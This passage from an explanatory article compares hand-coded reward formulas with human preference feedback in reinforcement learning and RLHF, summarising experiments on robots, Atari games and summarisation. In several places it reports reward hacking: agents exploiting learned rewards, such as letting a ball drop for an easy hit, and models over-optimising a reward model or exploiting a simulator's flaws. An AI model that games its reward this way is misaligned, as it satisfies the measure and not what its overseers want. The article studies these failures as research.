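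On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, the agent visited traps 274 times in its last 100 runs, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard learning method, which is the reported 93.6% reduction in reward hacking. This shows that the discount can keep an agent away from places where the annotators disagree, but the experiment assumes, rather than tests, that people disagree where rewards are misleading. If three people misjudged a trap in the same way, their scores would agree and the discount would barely change.

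The same problem affects Singha's test of robustness to noisy human feedback. As she raised the noise from 0% to 30%, her agent's average number of safety violations rose from 0.3 to 0.4, while the comparison agents' average rose from 6.2 to 23.4. But the noise was random, and random noise increases the disagreement that makes her agent cautious. Singha lists biases, fatigue and changing preferences as things the simulation leaves out, and calls for tests with people.

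Most of the protection may come from the discount rather than the annotators. In a test of the method's parts, a standard agent made 16.2 trap visits, an agent with the discount but no annotators made 4, and the full method made about 0.

An agent can also avoid traps without reaching the goal. On the ten-by-ten grid, a run lasts at most 80 steps, so any run that reaches the goal earns at least 10 − 8 = 2. The agent's mean reward was 1.23, so some runs never reached it. On a smaller grid, the agent's reported true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent gets by wandering for all 40 steps, although its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it reached the goal.

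### A simulator trained on human choices

The simulated judge in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* was trained on real human feedback. If people liked clear explanations and disliked padding, the simulator could learn those preferences without anyone having named either quality. It makes errors where its training data were thin or unrepresentative, and training it on more human choices can correct them. A hand-coded formula leaves out whatever its programmer didn't think of, and somebody has to rewrite it to fix the omission.

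The researchers deliberately chose a simulator much larger than the nine-billion-parameter models that learn from it, because human choices may also be too complex for the smaller models to represent. The choices of a scripted teacher, which follow a short formula, are easier to learn.

Researchers used the simulator to compare ways of collecting feedback. One method trained only on answers from the original language model. Another updated the model continually and asked about the pairs of answers for which its predictions were least certain. The second method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the first achieved with 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million choices.

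This evaluation is also partly circular, because the same simulator supplied the training choices and then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. A model that learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator would score higher. The tenfold saving therefore applies to learning the simulator's choices. It extends to learning people's choices only to the extent that the simulator predicts them, including on the unusual answers that training produces.

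### What simulated judges leave out

Kaufmann and colleagues think synthetic feedback should be a core part of testing because it makes experiments cheap and comparisons between methods consistent and fair. But they object to relying on it alone. A scripted teacher needs a reward formula, and in practice people turn to human feedback when they don't have one. Tests with synthetic feedback therefore leave out the settings that most need learning from human feedback.

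Some of the human problems on their list could become new settings in a scripted teacher. Fatigue, for instance, could be an error rate that rises during a session. Others would be harder to add, such as a person who misunderstands the task and consistently answers the wrong question, or a survey respondent who chooses the same option every time. People also answer at their own pace, and in one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a single labeller who departed from the usual schedule disrupted training.

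Simulation can also be misleading about how much human effort a method requires. Researchers usually compare methods by the number of answers they need, which is fair for a script because every answer takes it the same effort. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that some questions are harder for people than others, so a method that needs fewer answers may still take more of their time. In B-Pref, selecting the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain worked best, even though the tie variant marked more of these pairs as equal. A script labels near-ties instantly, but a person may have to watch both clips again and still have to guess.

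## What happened when real people replaced the formula?

A few research groups have trained agents on a scripted teacher's answers and, separately, on people's answers. The agents that learned from people usually did slightly worse, though on some tasks they did better and on a few they failed badly. Nearly all of these groups measured success with the coded task reward, and in a smaller number of experiments people also judged the results.

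### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. They repeated the training with 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher. Depending on the task, 700 human comparisons were about as effective as 350 to 700 scripted ones.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right, which learned much more from people than from the script. The coded reward for Ant already included a bonus for staying upright. But the written instructions told the contractors to put standing upright first, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Christiano and colleagues think this instruction guided learning better than the coded bonus did. The contractors were applying a rule that researchers had written, and a scripted teacher could have put standing first too. The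 one in the experiment used the benchmark's formula instead, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human judgment and how much from a better rule.

The instructions for the other robots were just as specific. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right and use its height to break ties. For a robot arm reaching for a target, they had to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a middling distance throughout over one in which it was close for part of the clip and far away for part of it. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how reliably people apply a stated criterion than of what they would have wanted without one.

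On seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers usually worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted answers, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, differed from one another and worked in bursts, which concentrated their answers on a few stretches of the agent's training. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that clips of less than two seconds were too confusing to judge.

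People did better than the script in Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An untrained agent almost never overtakes anyone by accident, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their comparisons also beat one trained directly on the game's score with the same learning algorithm.

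Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average five runs for the robots and three for the games. For two of the robots, one of the researchers supplied the human answers. Small differences between the human and scripted results therefore mean little, but the differences for Ant, Enduro and Qbert are large enough to need explaining.

### Why people's agents scored lower

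In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested agents on nine games with a different learning algorithm. The agents first learned from recordings of an expert player and then from up to 6,800 comparisons. Human answers beat scripted ones only in Beamrider, a shooting game. The two did about equally well in most games, but human answers were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

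With this algorithm, people no longer had an advantage in Enduro. Even without the expert recordings, an agent trained on scripted answers scored about 1,600 points, while Christiano and colleagues' algorithm had scored 0 with scripted answers. The contractors' encouragement had apparently made up for the earlier algorithm's failure to discover overtaking by itself.

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score. With any teacher, the reward model may fit the answers badly, or the agent may fail to earn the reward that the model assigns. Human teachers may also make labelling mistakes or want something other than points.

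The researchers plotted the learned reward against the game's own score. In most games, the reward model trained on scripted answers followed the score reasonably well, so the method could learn what the game rewards. They then made the scripted teacher give wrong answers at various rates. Their human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and errors at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous maze and rarely scores.

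In the three games where people did worst, the annotators' goals also differed from the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Mistakes and different goals both contributed to the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge, but the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered.

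The annotators probably wouldn't have chosen the way these agents behaved, so the problem wasn't only that the game's score failed to reflect what people wanted. Someone who marks down a death presumably doesn't want the character to stop exploring. Each judgment was sensible for its clip, but together the judgments rewarded this behaviour. The participants who wrote rewards for the food-and-water task made a similar error when they graded each situation separately.

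Some human imprecision did not matter. In Q*bert, the reward model trained on human comparisons could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a short clip, while the one trained on the script's comparisons could. Over 1,000 steps, both models' rewards tracked the game's score well. The earlier failure in Q*bert therefore doesn't mean that people can't teach the game, though the agent also had expert recordings the second time.

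### Fifty people for each comparison

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained agents to make a simulated two-legged walker stand, walk or run. For each task, one kind of agent learned from the coded task reward, one from a scripted teacher's answers and one from human answers.

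Every agent spent its first 10,000 steps moving about without any information about the task, so the first round of comparisons used the same clips for all three tasks and both kinds of teacher. Nine more rounds followed, one every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000. The agents then trained for another 310,000 steps without new comparisons.

In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. The researchers used the majority's answer and discarded pairs that most people couldn't judge, never more than 27 in a round. They trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs, or 1,000 over all of training, and repeated the experiment with ten different random selections. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

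With 50 votes on each pair, the majority would almost never get an obvious pair wrong, even if each person independently did so 10% of the time. A lasting difference between the crowd and the formula must therefore come from something other than individual mistakes, such as close pairs on which people are divided or a standard that many people share and the formula lacks.

Metcalf and colleagues scored each agent by dividing its return by that of an agent trained on the task reward for the same number of steps. A score of 1 means the two agents earned equal returns.

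| Period | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of comparisons, then 20,000 steps | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Full training, all steps | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
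| | Scripted | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

After the first round, the agents that learned from people were ahead on every task, even though the crowd's answers had matched the script's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The script never produced a tie, so every tie in the crowd's answers counted as a mismatch.

Metcalf and colleagues think those ties explain the early lead. An untrained walker mostly flails on the ground. A person can say that two such clips are equally bad, while the scripted teacher always ranks one higher, however small the difference. This explanation is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that simulated ties helped on one hard task. One could test it directly by adding ties to the scripted answers and checking whether the lead disappears.

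The early lead is also less impressive than a score of 1.01 suggests. After so little training, even an agent trained on the running reward has probably learned very little about running, so the score means only that two barely trained agents performed about equally well. In the full training runs, the human and scripted averages up to step 190,000 were within 0.02 of each other on every task.

The agents' scores diverged after the last round of comparisons. Over the remaining steps, the human-taught agent's average score was more than a third below the script-taught agent's for standing, and about 12% below for walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target, and that the reward models trained on their answers then generalised less well to behaviour nobody had judged.

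The votes only partly support this conclusion. Agreement among the participants rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If the clips had become too similar to judge, agreement would probably have fallen.

Standing is the most puzzling case because people largely agreed with one another about most of the clips by the eighth round, yet their agent fell furthest behind on this task. Over training as a whole, their answers also matched the script's less often for standing than for the other tasks. People may have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the formula's, or their reward model may have given poor predictions for postures the agent reached only later. The coded score would fall in both cases, so it can't be used to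 tell which explanation is right.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs on which people agree. They trained reward models on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 random ones.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

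The random selection did best for standing and walking, and the difference for running was small. A team that discards disputed pairs as noise may therefore lose useful information, such as which clips are nearly equal. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the groups with the most and least agreement shared 27 pairs.

### Ten answers instead of a thousand

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared human and scripted teachers using far fewer answers. Its agents learn from recordings of earlier behaviour and don't practise during training. The method starts with as few as 10 comparisons, then uses a video model to match unjudged clips to judged ones and automatically fills in answers for thousands of other pairs.

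The human answers for the two-legged walker and the one-legged hopper came from an earlier dataset. For the four robot-arm tasks, the researchers collected answers from people with no background in robotics. The second column gives results for agents trained on the same recordings with every reward set to zero.

| Recordings | All rewards zero | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
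| Hopper, half from an expert agent | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, half from an expert agent | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Walker, from a partly trained agent | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| **Average** | **54.2** | **78.6** | **75.5** |

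The averages are only a rough guide because they combine scaled returns for the first three rows with success rates for the other four. The whole difference between people and the script comes from the two sets of walker recordings. On the other five sets, people averaged slightly higher, at 75.6 against 75.2 for the script.

An agent that learns from recordings can do well without any reward by copying them. With the expert walker recordings, an agent whose rewards were all zero scored 100.7, which was better than the agent trained on human answers. Across all seven sets, human answers improved on zero rewards by 87% as much as scripted answers did.

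The table also leaves out a set of recordings, from a partly trained hopper, that would have made human answers look better. Scripted answers about these recordings didn't work with any of the methods tried, even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human answers instead. The agent trained on the human answers scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 for one trained on the coded reward itself.

With ten answers, people also have few chances to disagree with the formula, and a program supplies nearly all the other labels. The small gap in this experiment therefore isn't directly comparable to the larger one Metcalf and colleagues found after 1,000 comparisons.

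### A score that favours the script

Most of these experiments use the same coded formula to answer the scripted comparisons and to score the final agents. If people wanted something that the formula leaves out, an agent that learned that preference from them loses points.

In the household robot example, the formula subtracts 1 for each rug cell, so the direct route is worth 4 and the way round is worth 2. A robot that learns from the script to cross the rug scores 100%, while one that learns from the owner to go round it scores 50%. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that the owner was a poor teacher, even though her robot learned to do what she wants.

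With this kind of scoring, people can beat the script only by helping the agent learn the formula's goal faster or more reliably, as they did on Ant and, with the first algorithm, on Enduro. Noticing that the formula has the wrong goal doesn't raise the score.

How much this matters depends on how closely the task description follows the formula. It probably matters little in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, because the instructions named nearly the same goals as the coded rewards and the researchers had already removed the penalties on motor force, which viewers can't see. It may matter a great deal in the simulated hand tasks, where people disagreed with the task reward more than half the time.

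The interface can also bias people's answers towards the formula. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons between clips of a robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total coded reward above the animation. The researchers intended the number only as a loose guide, since people don't judge by it alone. But an unsure volunteer could pick the clip with the higher number, which would make human answers look more like scripted ones.

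A coded score can also miss faults in agents that learned from people. Metcalf and colleagues found that the walking behaviour their participants had taught was really a run, because both feet left the ground at once. The participants had used Christiano and colleagues' instructions for walking, which put moving to the right first and height second. The instructions don't ask for a foot to stay on the ground, so the participants' comparisons didn't establish whether the agent walked. Its average walking score after the last round was still 0.80.

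### When people judge the result

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to judge what the agent finally does. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for short summaries of Reddit posts. They compared a learned reward model with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one written by a person.

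The researchers tested both scores the same way. A language model wrote several summaries of each post, and a program kept the one with the highest score. People then compared it with the summary that the post's author had written. Choosing from more summaries optimizes the score more strongly, so the researchers could see how far they could optimize each score before quality stopped improving.

When the researchers optimised for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, including an earlier one that had learned from about three quarters as much data. Optimising a reward model too hard also eventually lowered people's ratings.

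ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When people compared two summaries from a model trained only to imitate human writing, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, that figure fell to about 50%, the level of chance. The learned reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time. A formula can therefore look moderately useful on ordinary output but stop being useful on the better output that a developer hopes to get from training.

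In the main experiment, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained against a learned reward over the original writers' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage from human feedback came from longer summaries. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, people still preferred summaries from their larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, over the writers' own about 65% of the time.

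This experiment has the opposite bias from the robot studies. The people who judged the summaries applied the same standard as those whose choices had trained the reward model. The researchers had also coached these judges closely and agreed with them on 77% of comparisons. The result shows that a learned reward captured this shared standard much better than word overlap did. Reddit users might have judged the summaries differently, but a developer who wants to satisfy a particular group has good reason to let that group do the grading.

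Human judges don't always find fault with coded rewards. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues wanted a video game character to move through a 3D level as a person would. Two earlier agents had trained on a reward for reaching a target quickly without dying. The researchers saw these agents swing the camera wildly, bump into walls and sometimes move too slowly.

The researchers wrote a penalty for each fault. The new agent lost 0.05 for each wall collision and 0.01 for each step in which it covered too little ground. It also lost reward for any camera turn above a set threshold. Reaching the target earned 1, so 20 collisions would cancel that reward. The researchers also let the agent turn by six different angles on each side, compared with three for the earlier agents.

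All three agents learned to reach the target in about 60 steps, or 12 seconds of play, so they performed the task about equally well. Judges recruited online watched pairs of videos, one of a human player and one of an agent, and said which looked more like a person moving. They could tell both earlier agents from people significantly better than chance, but not the new one.

Penalties that a programmer writes after watching an agent can therefore change how people perceive its behaviour. But the experiment also made the turning angles finer, which may account for some of the improvement. A result close to chance doesn't prove that the agent moved exactly like a person, since a larger group of judges might have noticed a difference. Milani and colleagues didn't train an agent on human comparisons, so their study doesn't show whether a learned reward would have done better or worse than the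 three penalties.

More recent tests don't settle this comparison either. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters judged humanoid robots that had all trained on coded rewards. Luu and colleagues used five human comparisons to teach a real robot arm to lift a banana. The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when their program filled in further answers and in 5 of 10 when it didn't. They had no agent trained on a hand-coded reward for the same task, so the experiment tests how to get more out of a few human answers, not whether human comparisons teach a robot better than a hand-coded reward does.

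## What do people's judgments contain that a formula leaves out?

When a person and a scripted teacher pick different clips, the person may have made a mistake or may have responded to something the formula doesn't measure. A coded reward usually adds up a few quantities measured at each step, so it omits anything that a single step doesn't reveal and anything its programmer didn't think of. Experiments have found several such omissions, although a better formula could have covered some of them.

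### What happened earlier in the clip

A mall robot that turns around once to avoid somebody may be behaving sensibly, but one that has just turned around five times looks broken. A formula that uses only the current step gives both robots the same reward if they are in the same place, moving at the same speed and at the same distance from everybody.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward model that can take such history into account. In the standard model, the reward for a step depends only on that step, and every step counts equally towards the clip's total. In their model, the reward for a step can depend on everything in the clip up to that point, and each step has its own weight:

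total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, calculates both the rewards and the weights. The weights depend on the whole clip, so a fall can count for more than the ordinary steps around it. The weights only help the model fit people's choices. The agent trains on the rewards, which the model calculates from the latest 100 steps.

The hardest test was AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. In one pair of three-second clips, the person's choice took account of which way the robot was heading, while the scripted teacher's did not. In another, the scripted teacher chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, even though that robot had flipped over. The table shows the average scores of agents trained on recordings, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

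| Task | Who compared the clips | Reward from current step only | Reward from history, with weights | Coded task reward, no comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | People | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Maze | Scripted teacher | 26.3 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted teacher | 79.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

In the maze, using history more than doubled the score with human comparisons. But it also nearly doubled the score with scripted comparisons, which came from a formula that ignores history, so most of the improvement can't come from context that only people noticed. Kim and colleagues suggest that their model also produces a reward that guides the agent better along the way.

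The hopping and walking tasks give better evidence that people use context. On these tasks, the new model added 21 points with human comparisons and less than one point with scripted ones. But more than four fifths of that 21-point gain came from a single set of hopper recordings, on which the standard model's scores varied enormously between runs.

The researchers judged all the clips themselves, following instructions they had written. In the maze, they were to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. They had therefore already described what the scripted teacher was missing, and a programmer could have written a penalty for each fault. The experiment shows that this formula left out things that mattered to the researchers, but a longer formula might have included them.

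### Where the behaviour is heading

A clip usually stops before the agent has finished its task. A scripted teacher's total ignores what would happen next, but people may take it into account. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret of a step = value of the best action − value of the action taken

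Here, an action's value assumes that the agent does as well as possible afterwards. If every action has a predictable result, the regrets of all the steps in a clip add up to

regret of a clip = value at the start − (rewards in the clip + value at the end)

Suppose the penalty weight is 2.5 and the household robot is already on the first rug cell. Its value there is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5. In one clip, it crosses the second rug cell onto the bare floor. In the other, it steps back off the rug and takes the first step of the route around it.

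| Clip | Rewards in the clip | Sum | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing on | −3.5, −1 | −4.5 | 9 | 4.5 − (−4.5 + 9) = 0 |
| Turning back | −1, −1 | −2 | 3 | 4.5 − (−2 + 3) = 3.5 |

Turning back has the higher sum because that clip contains no further rug penalty, but pressing on has the lower regret because the robot is nearly across and turning back means another seven steps to the goal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who judged by sums would choose turning back 92% of the time, while one who judged by regret would choose pressing on 97% of the time.

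If both clips continued until the robot reached its goal, the two measures would agree, because pressing on would earn 4.5 in total and turning back would earn 1. They conflict only because the clips stop early. This doesn't affect a penalty that goes directly into the agent's reward, because an agent trained that way estimates the value of what comes next itself. A programmer could also write a scripted teacher that judges by regret, but she would need to know the best action in every situation, which usually means solving the task first.

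To find out which measure fits people's choices better, the researchers taught volunteers to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Most moves cost a dollar or two, depending on the road surface. The volunteers then compared short stretches of driving. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

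The researchers measured each model's average loss on choices it hadn't trained on. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses are equivalent to assigning each actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

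Because it fit better, the regret model also led to nearly the best possible driving more often than the summed-reward model when there were fewer than about 180 comparisons. With about 180 or more, both models led to driving that good. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch it produced worse driving than moving at random.

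How much foresight people show depends partly on the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked three groups of nine people about the same pairs of routes. The first group saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking the second group which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers towards summed reward. Asking the third group which path showed better decision-making moved answers only slightly towards regret, by an amount that chance could explain, perhaps partly because people's answers already leaned that way without prompting.

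Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, which probably discouraged them from considering what would happen next. That instruction suits a reward model that fits summed reward, but it asks people to ignore something they would otherwise consider. This problem mostly disappears for language models, because judges usually compare complete answers. Each answer counts as a single step with nothing after it, so summed reward and regret give the same ranking.

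### What the agent is capable of

Regret is calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible after the clip ends, but a person may doubt that it will. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so somebody comparing two clips of safe driving has to guess how well the car will drive later. In the paper's model, people value each action based on how they expect the agent to behave.

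The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed traffic laws and overtook safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the drives were legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

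People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

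Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car, and participants who saw the crash did write more critical comments about the car's skills. The crash may also have reminded people that driving in general is dangerous. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because people would be more cautious under either one.

A fixed formula ranks two clips the same way however well the car can drive. A person can adjust her judgment to the car's ability, which helps if she understands that ability accurately. A simulated test on a grid with cliffs varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated judge believed it did. When half the agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.4 with a judge who knew this and −8.5 with one who assumed perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, its average return was 7.9 with a judge who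 knew this and 3.5 with one who assumed that half its moves were random. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but when a tenth of the moves were random, assuming perfect control worked better.

A hand-coded penalty has an advantage here if it goes directly into the reward. A clumsy agent that trains near a cliff falls off, loses reward and learns to keep away, so nobody has to estimate how clumsy it is. People who compare clips of successful driving don't see those falls. Dandekar and colleagues therefore suggest telling judges about the agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of comparisons.

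### Differences between clips with the same score

A formula gives equal totals to clips that people may find quite different. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate single clips of simulated robots instead of comparing pairs. Seven of them rated a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged hopper. Participants chose their own scales and could add a lower rating for a clip worse than any they had seen. They used between 4 and 12 levels.

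Participants often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar coded rewards. A simulated rater that sorts clips by coded reward would have put those clips in the same class. Some of the extra distinctions probably came from the written guidance, which told participants that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones. Others may have come from inconsistent rating. Researchers could tell a real distinction from a careless one by showing the same person the same clip twice.

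A rating also contains information that a comparison doesn't. Someone who finds two clips equally terrible can give both the lowest rating, but in a comparison can only mark them as equal.

The training method uses only the order of a person's ratings, so it doesn't matter that people use different scales. The program takes one clip from each of a person's rating levels, ranks the clips by the reward model's predicted return and adjusts the model to bring its ranking closer to the person's. The loss is the average squared difference between the two rankings, which is zero when they match. For example, if a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

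Agents that learned from people's ratings scored only slightly lower on the coded reward than agents that learned from simulated ratings. Kharyal and colleagues conclude that their method copes well with the variety in human ratings. The result also means that the extra distinctions people made did little harm to performance on the task as the formula defines it. The coded reward can't show whether those distinctions made the robots' movements more pleasing.

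### Doubt and disagreement

A formula gives every clip a number, so it can compare any two. People sometimes can't choose between two clips, and the reason may be useful. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". In a task where a robot had to balance a pendulum, they warned the contractors that many clips would show a fallen pendulum and many others would show one that had moved off the screen. Rating two fallen pendulums as equally bad is a judgment about the behaviour, whereas a person who can't see the pendulum lacks the information to judge.

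In the second case, a formula does better than a person because the program knows where the pendulum is. A "can't tell" answer then shows that the camera did not capture something a sensor could measure. In other cases, the person sees everything and still can't decide, perhaps because one robot is quick and the other is gentle. This suggests that the designer should find out how people want to trade speed against gentleness before she sets a penalty weight.

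Researchers usually discard information about when people are unsure. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to give as few "can't tell" answers as possible and left those answers out of the training data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also excludes them, but notes that one might try to learn from them. Participants in the rating study could skip any clip they were unsure about.

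A single penalty weight can just as easily hide disagreement between people. Suppose ten members of a household each compare the robot's way round with the direct route across the rug ten times. Six always choose the way round and four always choose the direct route, so the way round gets 60 of the 100 choices. The best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and the same calculation as before gives a penalty weight of about 2.2. With that weight, the robot goes round on every trip, even though four of the ten people always chose the direct route.

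In another household, nobody cares much about the rug, and each person chooses the route around it six times out of ten. The best-fitting weight is again 2.2, but everyone would accept either route. The first household may need a setting for each person or a conversation about the rug, but this one doesn't. Once a programmer has written 2.2 into the code, nobody can tell from the number which household it came from.

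A reward model doesn't automatically preserve this difference either. If it trains on everybody's answers together, it learns the same gap of 0.41 from both households. Taking the majority's answer for each pair, as Metcalf and colleagues did with their 50 votes, also discards the size of the split. To preserve the difference, researchers must record who gave each answer and use that record. Kharyal and colleagues did this by training a separate reward model for each participant, and published the original ratings without converting them to a common scale.

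### Goals that are hard to write down

For some goals, it isn't clear how a programmer would begin to write a formula. One example is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught the simulated hopper, a one-legged robot. With 900 comparisons, it learned to flip consistently, land upright and repeat the flip. A formula would have to describe the take-off, rotation and landing, and reward them in proportions that the robot couldn't exploit. A person comparing two clips only has to see which looks more like a backflip. She couldn't easily demonstrate the movement herself, because she would have to control the robot's joints.

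A simulated robot called Half-Cheetah also learned to move forward while standing on one leg, using 800 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars, using about 1,300 comparisons. It did so for much of each run but had trouble when the background changed. The Enduro goal seems easier to code, at least for a programmer who can read the game's count of cars passed and penalise any change in it.

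Kim and colleagues taught the hopper a double backflip. Their program collected 100 comparisons in each of three rounds. A reward model that used only the current step failed. The robot can be in the same position halfway through its first flip and its second, so the right reward depends on how many flips it has already completed.

These results are demonstrations. The researchers had no formula for a backflip, and therefore no score to report, so they published videos. They judged the single backflips themselves, knowing what they wanted and how the method worked. The experiments show that comparisons can teach a backflip, but not that a formula would have failed, because the researchers didn't report trying to write one. Comparisons did save them the work of finding a formula, which for other tasks has taken programmers many rounds of trial and error.

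### Costs that viewers can't see

People's judgments also leave things out. Viewers can't see torque, the motor force, on video, so Christiano and colleagues stopped penalising it.

Their reward model received the agent's actions as well as its observations, so it could have taken torques into account, but people's answers contained no information about them. Suppose two clips show the same movement, but in one the motors strain against each other. A person would call it a tie. Such ties don't train the reward model to score the gentler clip higher, so an agent trained on the model gets no extra reward for sparing its motors. A coded penalty can discourage this strain in one line, for example by subtracting a weight times the square of each torque at every step.

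Removing the penalty made the test fairer to people but the task less realistic. The owner of a real robot pays for electricity and worn-out motors whether or not she can see the strain. Kim and colleagues kept a penalty on effort in the coded reward for their hopper and walker, and they told the judges to prefer robots that used less energy. However, the judges saw only the videos, so they could respond to an unsteady landing but not to a large force that left the movement looking smooth.

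One remedy is to show people the hidden quantity. In an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the screen showed either the summed reward or the regret of each route. About 40 people saw each version, and both groups' choices shifted to fit the displayed number more closely, although nobody had told them to use it. Showing motor force beside each clip might have a similar effect, and people could decide for themselves how much force a smoother movement is worth. But someone has to know that force matters before she can display it, and if she knows that, she can also write a penalty for it. The penalty will apply to every step of training, not just to the few clips that people watch.

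## What goes wrong with reward models learned from people?

A reward model can mispredict people's choices, and the agent then trains on those errors. It can also accurately predict poor choices, because people sometimes prefer answers that are long, flattering or confidently wrong. Collecting more comparisons can correct the mispredictions, but it only reinforces these preferences.

### How over-optimisation happens

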